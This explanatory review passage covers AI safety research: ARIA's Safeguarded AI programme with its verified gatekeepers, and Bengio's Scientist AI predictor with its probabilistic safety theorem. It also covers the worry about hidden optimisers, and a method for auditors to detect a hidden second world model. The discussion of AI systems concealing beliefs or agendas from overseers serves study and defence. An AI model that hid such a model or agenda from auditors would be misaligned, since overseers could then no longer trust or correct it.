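*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, says such models are still difficult to construct and lists methods for building systems from smaller verified components as a research goal. The proof that safety is non-compositional doesn't rule this out, but each component's guarantee would have to specify what the component may be connected to. An explicit model of a whole city might also be too large for anyone to read, and Boyd and colleagues hope that splitting it into smaller machines would help.

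Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the British public research funder ARIA, develops tools for this approach. It cancelled a planned machine-learning project in 2025 because its director, David Dalrymple, expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary skills soon. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said the programme would instead broaden its mathematical tools, including for multi-agent systems that people can audit. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* sets out the revised plan of May 2026, which moves £18 million to these tools and begins with cybersecurity. The original plan aimed for a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs, which people still have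 to check.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes a system called Scientist AI with two separate parts. One builds a world model from causal hypotheses that explain the data, and the other, the inference machine, uses those hypotheses to estimate how likely answers to questions are. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't define the scope of the world model, which may include people's social and mental lives. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, works on the principle that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another.

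*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for one component, the predictor. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, and the predictor keeps no memory between queries. Separate code withholds any prediction whose release would, by the predictor's own estimate, raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

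A system can have memory and feedback even if its predictor lacks them. The surrounding code may supply a history of past queries, and a later training run may include records of what happened after earlier predictions. A safety argument based on the absence of memory and feedback would therefore have to cover the code and the later training too.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

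P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping possible predictors according to how far they miss the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Nobody can compute either number directly, so the argument depends on reasons to think they are small.

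Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of them. If each error were made by one predictor in a hundred, independently of the others, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the share depends heavily on how closely the errors are linked, because a single flaw, such as underestimating harm that builds up slowly, could cause all of them.

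Answers that are each acceptable can also be dangerous together. Suppose each of 100 released answers multiplies the odds of some harm by 1.05, which is too small an increase for the code to withhold any of them. If the effects accumulate, the odds rise about 130-fold, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1.3%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that anyone deploying such a system would have to check or assume that the total risk stays acceptable, and they suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers. They leave the question of whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also leaves larger agentic systems built on the predictor outside the scope of the argument.

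### A second model beside the explicit one

A system with an explicit world model may also contain an implicit one. The inference machine in the 2025 proposal is a neural network because exact calculation can be intractable. This network might learn things about people that aren't in any of the explicit hypotheses.

Bengio and colleagues partly accept this objection. In their 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes hypotheses in plain language, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. This exposes the beliefs that the predictor can put into words, but they concede that its network might contain others. They reply that a dangerous hidden optimiser would either show up in the explanations or have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which is unlikely under their theorem. This reply depends on the argument that R and C are small.

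A system can also use several conflicting models without hiding any of them. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) points out that a system's perception, planning, simulations, monitors and safety case may each interpret uncertainty and acceptable risk differently. For example, the planner's verifier might approve a timetable on the assumption that passengers believe the notices, while the notice writer has learned that they no longer do. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that even when a system's predictions are accurate, errors in its memory, planning or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions.

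An auditor could look for a second model by comparing the explicit one with a joint probe of the modules. Suppose the planner's explicit model predicts complaints correctly 70% of the time, while the probe, given the same notices, is right 85% of the time and clearly beats its controls. The modules then probably contain information about passengers that the explicit model lacks. Equal scores would be less informative, because a second model might predict something the auditor hadn't thought to test, such as which passengers will stop complaining if the planner ignores them.
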